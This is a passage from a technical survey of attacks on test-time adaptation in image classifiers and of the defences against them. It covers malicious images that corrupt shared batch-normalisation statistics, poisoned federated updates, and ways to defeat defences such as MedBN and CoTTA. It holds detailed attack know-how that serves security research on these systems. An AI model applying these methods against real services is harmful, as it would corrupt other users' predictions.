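The attack also worked on other network designs, though its success rate varied more. On CIFAR-100-C with 40 malicious images and test-time BN, it succeeded in 88.00% of trials on a VGG-19, 97.47% on a Wide ResNet and 100% on the ResNet-26. With ten malicious images, the rates were 42.13% on the VGG-19, 29.60% on the Wide ResNet and 46.80% on the ResNet-26. As on CIFAR-10-C, the Wide ResNet was harder to attack than the VGG-19 with few malicious images but easier with many.

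Training a network to withstand corruptions gave little protection. AugMix and DeepAugment alter the training images in many ways, which makes networks more accurate on ImageNet-C. With ten malicious images, the attack's success rate against test-time BN was 98.40% for a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix and 96.00% for one trained with DeepAugment. With five, the rates were 72.53% and 67.20%, compared with 80.80% for the standard network. These methods prepare a network for changes to the image it is classifying, whereas the attack changes the statistics used to normalise that image. Wu and colleagues also tested countermeasures designed for DIA, which lowered the success rates but did not rule out the attack.

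Park and colleagues extended the attack to segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel of an image. They used test-time BN to adapt a network trained on photographs of real streets to computer-generated ones, processing three images at a time. One malicious image changed the predicted class of a chosen pixel in another image to the attacker's chosen class in 69.17% of trials. When the attacker instead tried to disrupt predictions generally, the score for overlap between the predicted and correct regions fell from 25.43% to 17.11%. The attacker controlled a third of the batch, but batches this small are common when images are large.

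### Malicious images that look ordinary

If the attacker can change pixels without limit, the malicious images can look like random noise, which a person or an automatic filter could easily spot. The attacker may therefore want them to look like the rest of the batch. The attacker doesn't alter the targeted image, so it doesn't need to be disguised.

Wu and colleagues limited how far each pixel in the malicious images could move from its value in a real image. With five malicious images on ImageNet-C, a limit of 32/255, or about 13% of the pixel range, made little difference to the success rate. A limit of 8/255, or about 3%, makes the changes almost invisible. The attack then needed more images, but 32 in a batch of 200 still gave a success rate of nearly 100%, whereas 16 were enough without a limit.

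They also hid the attack in simulated weather, since more snow will not look suspicious in a batch of snowy photographs. They added artificial snowflakes to clean images and optimised the flakes' intensity and direction instead of individual pixels. For foggy batches, they optimised the pattern of the fog. With 20 malicious images and test-time BN, the attack succeeded in 64% of trials with snow and 84% with fog. Each figure comes from only 25 trials, so the difference may be due to chance.

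## How much must an attacker know for this to work?

Wu and colleagues assumed a malicious insider who knew the network's current weights and could read other users' images. Later researchers found that an ordinary customer of the service can do similar damage knowing only the published weights from which the network started, without anyone else's correct labels. But an attacker who cannot see the other images usually has to supply far more of the inputs, and the strongest results come from attackers who supply half of them.

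The dispute is about which of these an attacker would really have:

- the network's current weights, which change after every batch in methods such as Tent
- the other users' inputs
- the correct labels of those inputs
- knowledge of the adaptation method
- a place in the victim's batch

### TePA: attacking through a substitute network

*Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) describes TePA, an attack that requires little knowledge of the target model. The attacker can submit images and knows the adaptation method, but doesn't know the network's weights or architecture and doesn't use its outputs. Cong and colleagues defend the assumption that the attacker knows the method by comparing it with encryption, where experts examine published methods for weaknesses before anyone relies on them.

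The attacker trains a substitute network on similar data and designs the malicious images to mislead it. This can work because images that mislead one network often mislead others. In the experiments, the targets were ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The substitute for attacks on Tent was a VGG-11 trained on scaled-down ImageNet photographs. No pixel's value changed by more than about 13% of its range.

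The attacker chooses images to suit the adaptation method. Tent learns by making its predictions more confident, so the attacker looks for images on which the substitute's predictions are as uncertain as possible. Test-time training (TTT) uses a rotation task, so the attacker looks for images whose rotation the substitute gets wrong at all four angles.

An attacker needs no substitute model to disrupt a method called DUA, because images with added random noise are enough. DUA moves the stored BN statistics part of the way towards those of each new image. With the settings that Cong and colleagues used, the first image moves the statistics about 10% of the way and much later ones only about 0.5%. A noisy image therefore has the largest immediate effect soon after the service starts.

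In the best-known result, ten malicious images reduced TTT's accuracy from 76.20% to 41.83%. When malicious images made up a tenth of the inputs, accuracy fell by only 6.13 percentage points. The network used group normalisation, and TTT adapts to one image at a time, so the malicious images could not act through shared batch statistics. All the damage came from weight changes that the network kept, which means an attacker does not always need to put inputs in the victim's batch.

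### Attacking without seeing other users' inputs

In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues consider it unrealistic for an attacker to have the insider's knowledge of the current weights or view of other users' inputs. They also object that TePA sends its malicious images before the service has started adapting to other users' images. Repeated trial queries are a problem too, because they could raise an alarm and each one changes the network the attacker is trying to measure.

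Their own attacker is grey-box, meaning it knows only part of the system, here the network's design and starting weights. The attacker keeps a private copy of the network and trains it to reproduce each prediction the service returns for the attacker's images, so the copy roughly follows the real network as it adapts.

The copying method requires the service to return probabilities, not just a label, but it doesn't need the raw scores behind them. *Adapting in the Dark* (2026), which examined commercial services such as Google Cloud Vision, treats the probabilities as available to users and the raw scores as hidden.

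The attacker starts with ordinary images whose labels are known and alters them until the copy of the network misclassifies them. The altered images must still produce internal activations close to those of the originals. If the network represents them very differently from ordinary images, what it learns from them has little effect on its predictions for other users' images.

Su and colleagues tried two versions of the attack. One makes the network uncertain among all the wrong labels, which causes large weight updates in methods like Tent. The other makes it confident in a wrong label, so the images get past filters that reject uncertain inputs. The table gives the error, in per cent, on benign CIFAR-10-C images when half of the stream was malicious.

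| Method | No attack | Uncertain images | Confidently wrong images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 19.72 | 73.86 | 54.07 |
| EATA | 18.03 | 29.73 | 45.20 |
| SAR | 18.94 | 24.56 | 26.80 |
| ROID | 16.37 | 17.00 | 19.06 |
| CoTTA | 16.46 | 17.54 | 18.12 |

Without adaptation, the network's error was 43.81%, so the attack could make Tent and EATA perform worse than not adapting. It barely affected ROID and CoTTA. The attacker could also make large changes, altering each pixel by up to 30% of its range.

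The private copy gave the attacker most of the benefit of knowing the exact current weights. For the confidently wrong images, the average error over Tent, EATA and SAR was 27.74% when the attacker used only the starting weights, 42.02% with the private copy and 45.48% with the real current weights.

Su and colleagues conclude that test-time adaptation is more robust than earlier work had suggested. They base this partly on how badly older attacks did under the rules they set. For example, Wu and colleagues' attack raised Tent's error only from 19.72% to 26.04%, and EATA's from 18.03% to 18.94%.

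That comparison changed the attack considerably. The attacker had only the starting weights and used half of the available images as stand-ins for the victims'. The attacker's images were probably not in the same batches as the victims'. The paper's main text describes mixed batches, but its appendix describes malicious batches placed between benign ones. In separate batches, the attack could not use the shared statistics it was designed to exploit. The poor results show that the attack depends on sharing the victim's batch, but not that sharing a batch is safe.

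### Attacking without true labels

Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation*, objected to another of Wu and colleagues' assumptions, that the attacker knows the correct labels of other users' images. The attacker needs these labels to cause as many errors as possible, but even an insider would normally see only the network's predictions.

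Rifat and colleagues repeated the attack with predicted labels in place of true ones. On CIFAR-10-C, with 40 malicious images in a batch of 200, the attack raised test-time BN's error from 19.98% to 34.11% when it used true labels, but only to 21.04% when it used predicted ones. They attribute the smaller increase to mistakes in the predicted labels. But the unattacked network classified about 80% of the images correctly, so most of the predicted labels were right, and the wrong ones may not explain the whole difference.

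The objection does not apply to the targeted attack, because an attacker who wants to give one image a chosen wrong label only has to know that the label is wrong.

Rifat and colleagues then designed an attack that uses no labels, the Feature Collapse Attack (FCA). It works on the network's last internal representation of each image, just before the final classification. In a well-trained network, images of one class form a tight cluster there, and the network in effect assigns each image to the class with the nearest centre. FCA chooses malicious images that

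- push each benign image away from the centre of its predicted class,
- pull the benign images towards the overall average, which makes the classes harder to tell apart, and
- make each benign image's representation change as much as possible when the network adapts.

The last of these had the largest effect, raising test-time BN's error to 34.33% by itself. All three together raised it to 38.87%. The table gives test-time BN's percentage error on three benchmarks when no pixel of the malicious images changes by more than about 3% of its range.

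| Benchmark | No attack | Earlier attack, true labels | Earlier attack, predicted labels | FCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 19.98 | 34.11 | 21.04 | 38.87 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 51.44 | 64.21 | 52.21 | 64.03 |
| ImageNet-C | 43.78 | 51.54 | 46.29 | 51.06 |

FCA matched or beat the attack that uses true labels, so withholding labels from an attacker gives little protection. FCA still requires access to the other images in the batch, because the attacker computes their representations at every step. Nguyen and Nguyen's comparison of attacks lists FCA as needing no access to user data, which does not fit this procedure. The attacker must also know the adaptation method.

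In a further test, the attacker had only the starting weights. FCA then raised error on CIFAR-10-C to 36.03% for test-time BN and 35.98% for Tent, about 2 to 3 points lower than with the current weights. Test-time BN never changes its weights, so something else in the experiment must have caused its difference, and that could have affected Tent's result too. Either way, an attacker who can see the batch gains little from also knowing the current weights.

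### One batch or many

Su and colleagues found adaptation fairly robust, while Rifat and colleagues found it vulnerable even without labels. Their different settings explain much of the disagreement. The next table shows how many percentage points each attack added to the error on benign CIFAR-10-C images when the attacker supplied 20% of the inputs. For Su and colleagues, it uses the stronger of their two versions.

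| Method | Su and colleagues, apparently in separate batches | Rifat and colleagues, in the same batch |
|---|---|---|
| Test-time BN | not tested | 18.89 |
| Tent | 41.80 | 18.23 |
| EATA | 10.53 | 17.10 |
| SAR | 2.40 | 17.63 |

When the malicious images shared a batch with the victims, every method lost about the same amount of accuracy, although the methods update their weights in very different ways. The attack probably worked through the test-batch statistics, which all of them used for normalisation. When the malicious images were in separate batches, the losses varied widely, depending on how each method updated its weights and what it kept between batches. The two studies used different networks, corruption severities and pixel limits, so the sizes of the losses are only roughly comparable.

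An attack through the statistics takes effect immediately and normally ends with the batch, whereas the effects of an attack through the weights accumulate if the service keeps its updates. Those effects can then reach everyone who uses the service afterwards, even if their inputs never share a batch with the attacker's.

Small changes can build up. If each malicious batch moves a weight by a small amount $d$ in the same direction, the weight has moved by $kd$ after $k$ batches. If the service resets the network every $R$ batches, the movement never exceeds $Rd$. If it restores a random 1% of the weights at each step, as CoTTA does, the average movement levels off at about $100d$.

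Wu and colleagues did not test for this build-up, because they designed their images for a single batch. Su and colleagues more than tripled Tent's error with images designed to mislead its updates over a long stream.

TePA's goal of maximum uncertainty had little effect when Rifat and colleagues used it to design images for an attack within one batch. Tent's error rose only from 19.72% to 20.81%. They point out that the cumulative threat would disappear if resets were frequent or if the attacker could take part only occasionally. Neither condition would prevent an attack within a single batch.

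### Attacking with only the starting weights

In Nguyen and Nguyen's attack, published in May 2026, the attacker's images share a batch with other people's, and the attacker knows very little. The attacker has the network's design and its published starting weights, but does not know the adaptation method, its settings, the updated weights or anyone else's images. The goal is to make the network give a chosen label to any image that carries a particular mark, whatever the image shows.

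The attacker practises on their own images, some of which stand in for the victims and carry the mark. The attacker alters others so that the marked images get the chosen label when the network normalises them all together. The attacker regroups the images at random many times to find alterations that should also work alongside unfamiliar images.

Nguyen and Nguyen tested five methods: Tent, EATA, SAR, DeYO and RPL, which learns from the network's own predicted labels. The two marks were a faint wave pattern across the whole image and a set of patches in its corners. The table gives the range of attack success rates, in per cent, across the five methods.

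| Benchmark | Marked images, no attack | Wave pattern | Corner patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 2.8–3.6 | 89.6–95.9 | 79.3–93.3 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 0.1–1.0 | 66.9–81.5 | 88.0–93.5 |
| ImageNet-C | 0–0.1 | 95.2–97.0 | 88.5–92.5 |

Predictions for unmarked images stay close to normal.

The rehearsals contributed a great deal to this success. The original attacks by Su and colleagues and by Rifat and colleagues gave marked CIFAR-10-C images the chosen label in only 5% to 9% of trials. When Nguyen and Nguyen added rehearsals, the rates rose to between 23% and 63%.

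The malicious images do not depend on the victim's batch, so the attacker can also prepare them in advance and avoid the time pressure of having to read the batch first.

This attack requires less knowledge but more control over the inputs. In the main tests, the attacker supplied half of each batch of 200. The average success rate fell to about 60% when the attacker's share varied evenly between 10% and 50%, and to about 38% when the share was mostly near 10%. The success rate also depended on the network. The table's CIFAR-10-C results are for a ResNet-32, and with a ResNet-50 the rates ranged from 37% to 76%.

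The victim's image must also carry the mark. An attacker might put a sticker on an object that the victim's camera will see, or hide a pattern in a picture that the victim's software will process. Unlike Wu and colleagues' insider, this attacker can't see the victim's image, but must have some influence over its contents.

The table below compares what the attacks require. "Share" is the proportion of inputs the attacker supplied in the main tests or in tests with smaller amounts.

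| Attack | Weights known | Sees others' inputs | Needs others' true labels | Knows the method | Same batch as victim | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Current | Yes | Only to cause general errors | Usually unnecessary | Yes | 2.5–20% |
| Cong and colleagues | None | No | No | Yes | No | 10%, or ten images in all |
| Su and colleagues | Starting | No | No | Helps in choosing a version | Apparently not | 10–50% |
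| Rifat and colleagues | Current or starting | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 5–40% |
| Nguyen and Nguyen | Starting | No | No | No | Yes | 10–50%, plus a mark on the victim's image |

### Damage that spreads between devices

Malicious inputs can also affect people who never send their data to a shared service. In federated personalisation, each device adapts a copy of a common network to its own images, which stay on the device. It sends its weight changes to a server, which averages them with those from other devices and sends the result back to all of them.

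In *FedPoisonTTP*, the attacker is a malicious client that receives the common network in each round. It therefore has recent weights without inside help, but it cannot see the other clients' images or their individual updates. It estimates their combined update from how the common network changed in earlier rounds. It then designs images much as Su and colleagues' attacker does, adapts its copy of the network to them and sends the resulting changes to the server.

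The experiments used ten clients. In the main tests, five of them were malicious and half of the images in their batches were poisoned, although the paper describes the threat as a single malicious client. The table gives the percentage accuracy on honest clients, with and without averaging.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, no attack | CIFAR-10-C, attack | CIFAR-100-C, no attack | CIFAR-100-C, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
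| Tent, no averaging | 81.08 | 80.97 | 68.59 | 67.18 |
| Tent, averaging | 81.19 | 77.95 | 68.13 | 55.15 |
| CoTTA, no averaging | 81.78 | 78.45 | 66.24 | 61.73 |
| CoTTA, averaging | 81.61 | 74.82 | 65.94 | 50.67 |

On CIFAR-100-C, the attack removed nearly all the benefit of adapting. A network that never adapted scored 53.24% on the honest clients, slightly less than Tent and more than CoTTA when both were under attack.

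Some of these losses must have a cause other than the attack. Without averaging, malicious clients cannot affect honest ones, yet CoTTA's accuracy on honest clients fell by 3.33 points on CIFAR-10-C and 4.51 points on CIFAR-100-C. The two figures may be averages over different sets of clients. If we subtract the losses that occurred without averaging, the attack lowered accuracy by about 3 points on CIFAR-10-C and 11 to 12 on CIFAR-100-C with either method.

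Knowing the exact weights again made little difference. In one comparison using Tent, honest clients scored 77.44% on CIFAR-10-C when the attacker knew the weights and 77.47% when the attacker estimated them.

This damage accumulates and passes through the averaged weights. The malicious images never share a batch with an honest client's images, so keeping users' inputs in separate batches would not stop it.

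### Evidence from real services

Nguyen and Nguyen state that they did not target deployed systems. The other experiments described here also used research networks and benchmark images. These experiments show that the attacks can work under stated conditions, but not that anyone has used one against a real service.

A real service would be open to these attacks only if it adapts during use, accepts inputs from people who do not trust one another, and either groups those inputs or carries its updates forward. Cong and colleagues mention self-driving cars and medical diagnosis as uses of test-time adaptation. A stranger cannot upload images to a car that adapts only to its own camera, but could still change what is in front of the camera.

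The required share of inputs is another obstacle. To supply half of a busy service's inputs, an attacker would need to send as many images as all other users combined, and the provider would probably notice. Supplying half would be much easier on a quiet service with small batches, where two images could make up half of a batch of four. The experiments set the attacker's share in advance, but on a real service it would depend on traffic, account limits and how the software groups requests.

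## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Some defences weaken the link between the inputs in a batch. They keep most of the accuracy that test-batch statistics add and make attacks fail more often, but none tested so far stops attacks altogether. Removing the link stops every attack that works through shared statistics, but the service loses accuracy, speed or the ability to adapt automatically.

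To be worth recommending, a defence must lower the attack success rate and keep the network accurate under distribution shift when nobody is attacking, since that accuracy is the reason for adapting at all. Tests should also include attackers who know about the defence, because inputs designed to beat it may succeed where inputs designed for an undefended network fail.

### Blending in the training statistics

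Malicious inputs cannot change the training statistics, so mixing these back in limits what an attacker can do. Wu and colleagues used

$$\bar\mu = \tau\mu_s + (1-\tau)\mu_t, \qquad \bar\sigma^2 = \tau\sigma_s^2 + (1-\tau)\sigma_t^2 ,$$

where $s$ marks the training statistics and $t$ those of the test batch. Schneider and colleagues proposed the same blend for small batches, but here the operator sets the weight $\tau$ directly. With $\tau=0$ the layer uses only the test batch, and with $\tau=1$ only the training statistics. Wu and colleagues describe these two extremes the wrong way round in one sentence, in both the first version of their paper and the published one, but the formula and the rest of the text agree.

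Repeating the earlier derivation with the blended statistics gives the influence of input $i$ on input $j$:

$$\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i} = -\frac{1-\tau}{n\bar\sigma}\left(1 + \frac{(x_i-\mu_t)(x_j-\bar\mu)}{\bar\sigma^2}\right).$$

If the two sets of statistics agree, this is the original formula multiplied by $1-\tau$. With $\tau=0.6$, each input keeps 40% of its influence within a layer, so 20 malicious images have about as much influence as eight did before. That may still be enough for an attack to succeed, since five malicious images in a batch of 200 already gave a success rate of about 80% on ImageNet-C.

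In the earlier batch of four, the attacker had to raise the fourth activation from 3 to 3.9 to change the third input's label from "dog" to "cat". With $\tau=0.6$ and training statistics of 1.5 and 1.118, the attacker has to raise the fourth activation to just over 5.

Wu and colleagues varied $\tau$ on ImageNet-C with 20 malicious images in each batch of 200. Raising $\tau$ generally lowered the attack's success rate, and accuracy on corrupted images began to fall only when $\tau$ exceeded 0.6. They therefore recommend 0.6.

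They also normalised the last BN layers with training statistics alone, because malicious inputs change the statistics most in the last few layers. They kept $\tau=0.6$ in the other layers. Doing this for eight layers cut the attack's success rate on a standard ResNet-50 by about 40 percentage points. Doing it for 16 lowered the network's accuracy on corrupted images by only about 2 points.

The best combination of blending and layer choice cut the attack's success rate on the standard network from 100% to about 50%, with a negligible loss of accuracy. The attack used 20 malicious images, and Wu and colleagues expect that using more could restore its success rate.

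Park and colleagues retested this combination against attackers who knew about it, at the highest corruption severity. It reduced the attack success rate against test-time BN from 97.78% to 32.18% on ImageNet-C, from 91.78% to 16.62% on CIFAR-100-C and from 83.91% to 33.91% on CIFAR-10-C. The defence helped much less against an attack on every prediction at once, which produced an error on ImageNet-C of 77.28% with the defence and 81.46% without it.

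### Adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training uses images altered to make the network misclassify them, so that it learns to resist such changes. Wu and colleagues reasoned that these images also shift the BN statistics during training, which should make the network less sensitive to such shifts at test time. They tested two published ResNet-50s trained this way.

With eight malicious images in a batch of 200, the attack's success rate on ImageNet-C was about 80 percentage points lower than on the standard network. With 32 malicious images, the success rate still exceeded 70%. Adding the blend with $\tau=0.6$ reduced it to about 20% for 20 malicious images. Test-time BN also made these networks considerably more accurate on corrupted images, so the defence does not cancel the benefit of adapting.

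However, the operator has to train or obtain a different network. Park and colleagues consider this impractical for test-time adaptation, which usually starts from a finished model without access to its training.

Wu and colleagues ran most of their defence tests on plain test-time BN. Their attack does not account for weight updates, so a method that uses them could have looked safer than it is.

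### Replacing the mean with a median

Park and colleagues designed MedBN (median batch normalisation) for the same problem. It needs no retraining and fits into any method that recomputes BN statistics. For each channel, it replaces the mean with the median $\eta$ and measures the spread around that:

$$\eta = \operatorname{median}(x_1,\dots,x_n), \qquad \rho^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\eta)^2 .$$

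Their theorem compares the mean and the median when an attacker controls $m$ of the $n$ values. If the attacker sets all $m$ to the benign mean plus $L$, the overall mean moves by $mL/n$. Since $L$ can be as large as the attacker likes, a single value can move the mean any distance. If $m<n/2$, more than half of the values are benign, so the median stays between the smallest and largest benign values.

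The median can still move within the benign range. If 20% of the activations are malicious and very large, it moves to the 62.5th percentile of the benign values. For normally distributed activations, that is 0.32 standard deviations above the benign median, rising to 0.97 if 40% are malicious. The theorem also treats the benign values as fixed, but in deeper layers, earlier layers have already changed them.

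A larger gap lies in the variance, which is still a mean of squared deviations. It has no upper limit, and it is never smaller than the ordinary variance:

$$\rho^2 = \sigma^2 + (\mu-\eta)^2 .$$

MedBN limits how far an attacker can shift a channel, but not how much they can squeeze it. As the malicious activations grow, $\rho$ grows with them while each benign value's distance from the median stays bounded, so every normalised benign value tends to zero. Ordinary BN also squeezes the benign values together, but towards a nonzero number. In both cases the channel stops distinguishing the benign inputs. If a fifth of the activations are malicious, they must lie about 22 benign standard deviations away to shrink the benign spread to a tenth with MedBN, and about 25 with ordinary BN.

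The batch of four shows both effects. Its median is 1.5 whether the fourth activation is 3 or 11. When it is 11, ordinary BN gives the third input a value of −0.342, while MedBN gives it 0.104, which keeps its sign positive. But 0.104 is below the "cat" score of 0.2, so the label still changes. With MedBN, the attacker has to raise the fourth activation to about 6.2 to change the label.

### How well the median works

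Park and colleagues tested MedBN on batches of 200 images, of which 40 were malicious for the CIFAR benchmarks and 20 for ImageNet-C. They also tried a version that removes the gap in the variance by measuring spread with the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median of the values' distances from their median. The table gives percentages for test-time BN with each kind of statistic.

| Benchmark | Statistics | Error, no attack | Targeted attack success | Error, attack on all predictions |
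|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Mean and variance | 14.92 | 83.91 | 31.02 |
| CIFAR-10-C | MedBN | 15.19 | 19.16 | 22.34 |
| CIFAR-10-C | Median and MAD | 18.40 | 2.93 | 23.46 |
| CIFAR-100-C | Mean and variance | 40.08 | 91.78 | 59.80 |
| CIFAR-100-C | MedBN | 40.77 | 2.80 | 48.55 |
| CIFAR-100-C | Median and MAD | 46.13 | 0.13 | 53.41 |
| ImageNet-C | Mean and variance | 66.62 | 97.78 | 81.46 |
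| ImageNet-C | MedBN | 69.55 | 0.36 | 69.74 |
| ImageNet-C | Median and MAD | 85.08 | 0.27 | 84.99 |

MedBN nearly eliminated the targeted attack on ImageNet-C and CIFAR-100-C, and cut its success rate on CIFAR-10-C to about one in five. Without an attack, MedBN lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point on the CIFAR benchmarks and by about 3 points on ImageNet-C. This loss may occur because the network was trained with means but MedBN uses medians, which differ from means when a channel's activations are skewed.

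MAD gave even lower attack success rates but reduced accuracy far more. Its error of 85.08% on ImageNet-C is higher than the 82.0% that an unadapted ResNet-50 had in the EATA experiments. Part of the loss may be avoidable, because Park and colleagues' formula does not rescale the MAD to match the standard deviation. For normally distributed activations, the MAD is about 0.67 standard deviations, so dividing by it makes the normalised values about 1.5 times too large.

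MedBN's protection weakened as the attacker supplied more of the batch. On CIFAR-10-C, increasing the number of malicious images from 10 to 80 raised the attack success rate from 7.07% to 38.27% with MedBN, and from 21.60% to 99.47% with ordinary BN. In the segmentation test, MedBN reduced the attack success rate from 69.17% to zero, but lowered the overlap score without an attack from 25.43% to 24.24%.

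The moving average described earlier, which gives the current batch a weight of 20%, protected CIFAR-10-C about as well as MedBN did, with an attack success rate of 18.18%. Combining the two lowered the rate to 8.67%. But a moving average adapts more slowly when conditions change, and Park and colleagues describe its weight as a trade-off between robustness and adaptation.

They also attacked every batch in the stream instead of just one. This raised Tent's error on CIFAR-10-C from 28.13% to 35.70% with ordinary BN, and from 20.30% to 25.84% with MedBN. Damage accumulating in the weights cannot explain all of the increase, because plain test-time BN carries nothing from one batch to the next and its error also rose, from 31.02% to 35.30%.

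### Attacks that get past the median

Park and colleagues' attacker knew about MedBN and designed the malicious images against a model that used it. In a further test on Tent, the attacker also had to keep the median of the malicious inputs close to that of the benign ones. The attack success rate on CIFAR-10-C then fell from 18.36% to 7.47%. But this requirement only restricts the attacker and doesn't help them exploit the variance, so the test shows little about MedBN's main weakness.

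Nguyen and Nguyen point to a different weakness, gradient masking. The attacks use derivatives to decide how to change each pixel. A median depends only on the one or two middle activations, so its derivative with respect to all the others is zero, and the derivatives give the attacker's search little guidance. A defence can therefore make this search fail without making the network much safer. With MedBN the masking is only partial, because the variance still depends on every activation.

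Their attacker avoids the problem by designing the malicious images on the original network with ordinary BN. Images that shift the mean in that network also shift MedBN's median-based statistics enough for the attack to work. On CIFAR-10-C, MedBN only reduced the attack's average success rate across five adaptation methods and two marks from about 88% to 78%. Individual rates with MedBN ranged from 71.85% to 84.44%.

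This does not contradict the theorem, which applies only when the attacker controls less than half of the values. Nguyen and Nguyen's attacker supplied half of each batch, and some of the victims' images also carried the attacker's mark. They tested MedBN only at this share, so it is unknown whether images designed on ordinary BN would also defeat MedBN when they make up 10% or 20% of a batch. So for now, the low attack success rates that Park and colleagues reported are good evidence that MedBN resists the attacks they tried, but weaker evidence that it resists attacks in general.

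### Filtering out suspicious inputs

The filters in EATA, SAR and SoTTA reject uncertain inputs, so they miss malicious images that the network classifies confidently. Most of the malicious images that Park and colleagues examined on CIFAR-10-C had low entropy, meaning the network was confident about them. These images made up 20% of each batch before filtering and at least 15% of the inputs that passed. Nguyen and Nguyen's malicious images had even lower entropy than the benign ones.

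SAR searches for stable weights to limit the damage from inputs with large gradients, but most of the malicious images had small gradients. The targeted attack still succeeded against SAR in 77.42% of trials on CIFAR-10-C and 64.53% on ImageNet-C.

EATA's filters also leave rejected inputs in the batch statistics. A service could drop these inputs, but it would then have to process the rest of the batch again, and malicious inputs with confident predictions would remain in it.

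Nguyen and Nguyen also tested a defence that tries to remove an attacker's mark from an image before the network classifies it. For corner-patch marks, the attack's success rate fell from 79–93% to 51–66%. This defence acts on the victim's image and leaves the contaminated statistics in place.

### Augmentation, averaging and restoration

In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su and colleagues tested which parts of existing methods protect against their attacks. They started from simple entropy minimisation, the method behind Tent, and added four safeguards:

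- an entropy threshold, which on CIFAR-10-C admits an input only if the network gives its preferred class a probability of roughly 97% or more
- augmentation, which trains the network to give altered copies of an image the same prediction as the original
- weight averaging, as in CoTTA's teacher network
- random restoration of the original weights, also as in CoTTA

The table gives the error, in per cent, on benign CIFAR-10-C images when half of the stream was malicious. Each column covers one of the two versions of the attack.

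| Safeguards | Confidently wrong images | Uncertain images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.07 | 73.86 |
| Restoration | 29.68 | 50.68 |
| Threshold | 46.24 | 35.86 |
| Threshold and augmentation | 24.01 | 20.05 |
| Threshold, augmentation and averaging | 20.22 | 19.76 |
| All four | 20.41 | 20.30 |

With three of the safeguards, the error under attack was close to the 19.72% that Tent had without an attack. As expected, the threshold helped much more against uncertain images than against confidently wrong ones. Of the safeguards added after it, augmentation reduced the error most. Restoration helped when used alone but added nothing to the other three. These safeguards need not reduce ordinary accuracy, since CoTTA, which uses augmentation, averaging and restoration, had an error of 16.46% without an attack.

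The results mainly concern damage caused by changes to the model's weights. Su and colleagues apparently sent the malicious images in separate batches, so their test does not measure how well the same safeguards protect a victim whose images share a batch with the attacker's.

Nguyen and Nguyen tested CoTTA with shared batches. It reduced their attack's success rate to about 13%, making it one of the more effective defences they tried. Applying ordinary alterations such as blurring, cropping and flipping to the malicious images raised the rate to about 41%. They had not designed this version specifically to defeat weight averaging, so a more determined attacker might do better.

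They attribute the recovery to the altered images having a more consistent effect on the weights, which builds up in the average instead of cancelling out. Augmentation may matter at least as much as averaging, because a pattern that survives blurring and cropping is also more likely to survive CoTTA's own alterations of its inputs. Su and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since augmentation reduced the error more than averaging did. Augmentation also accounts for much of CoTTA's computation, because the network must process the extra copies.

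*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes a defence that wraps around existing methods and targets malicious inputs that affect both current predictions and later updates.

### Random batches and hidden inputs

A service could try to protect its users by keeping their images private and assigning requests to batches at random. Wu and colleagues tested both measures on ImageNet-C images with Gaussian noise, using test-time BN. The attacker still targeted a particular image but designed the malicious images alongside noisy training images instead of the real batch.

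With five malicious images, the attack succeeded 92% of the time when the attacker could see the batch, 64% when the attacker could not, and 60% when the service also chose the batches at random. With ten, it succeeded every time in all three settings. These figures cover a single corruption, so they probably come from only 25 trials each.

To cope with random batches, the attacker made all the malicious images identical, so it did not matter which of them landed in the victim's batch. But the attacker had to spread them across the whole stream. The attacker must supply 5% of all inputs to get an average of ten malicious images into the victim's batch of 200. If the service processes 100 such batches, that takes 1,000 images instead of ten. With random batching, the attack therefore needs more images and is easier to notice, but it is still possible.

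### Removing the link

Several measures stop one user's input from affecting another's prediction through the normalisation statistics. They also stop influence through the weights if the weights stay fixed, are separate for each user, or are reset after every input.

| Measure | Which inputs can still affect a prediction? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training statistics only | Its own | No correction for new conditions |
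| Stored statistics from a trusted batch | Its own and those in the stored batch | Someone must notice when conditions change |
| Separate batches for each user | The same user's | Poor statistics for users with few or similar inputs |
| Blending with the input's own statistics | Its own | Most of the accuracy gain |
| MEMO with a reset | Its own | Speed |
| Layers that compute statistics from one input | Its own | A different network, or retraining |

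Stored statistics keep the most accuracy for the least effort. In the experiments with stored first batches, a few dozen to a few hundred images from the right conditions gave nearly the full benefit. The images don't need labels, but they must have a normal mix of contents. The drawback is that the statistics stay fixed when conditions change.

If each account's images are batched separately, an attacker gains nothing by opening many accounts, because each account affects only its own predictions. But many users send only a few images, and test-time BN can then do worse than the training statistics. Waiting for more images delays the answer, and a user who photographs only dogs will still have an unrepresentative batch. Blending in training statistics would reduce the problems caused by both small and unrepresentative batches.

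Separating inputs by account may still mix different people's images. An app that checks pictures uploaded by strangers, for example, may send them all to the service from one account, and they would then share a batch. The weights must also be kept separate, as well as the statistics. Tent changes so few parameters that storing a separate set for each user is feasible, whereas CoTTA changes all of them. If the service later averages the users' weights, as in the federated system that *FedPoisonTTP* attacks, one user's inputs can again affect another's predictions.

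Adapting to one input at a time needs no assumptions about users. Wu and colleagues note that such methods avoid the risk but usually perform worse than batch methods. Blending in a single image's own statistics gives only a modest gain, and MEMO is slow.

With group or layer normalisation, one input cannot change another's prediction in a single pass through the network. These methods suit only operators who can choose the network from the start, because replacing the BN layers in a finished network would change its calculations and require at least some retraining. With any defence, an operator can use an automatic check to confirm that a prediction stays the same when the other inputs change.

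### If the stored batch was malicious

Stored statistics are vulnerable if an attacker can supply some of the images used to compute them. Suppose a service computes its statistics from the first 200 images it receives, and ten of them are malicious. Those ten affect every later prediction until the operator replaces the statistics, whereas with test-time BN they could affect at most the predictions for the other 190 images.

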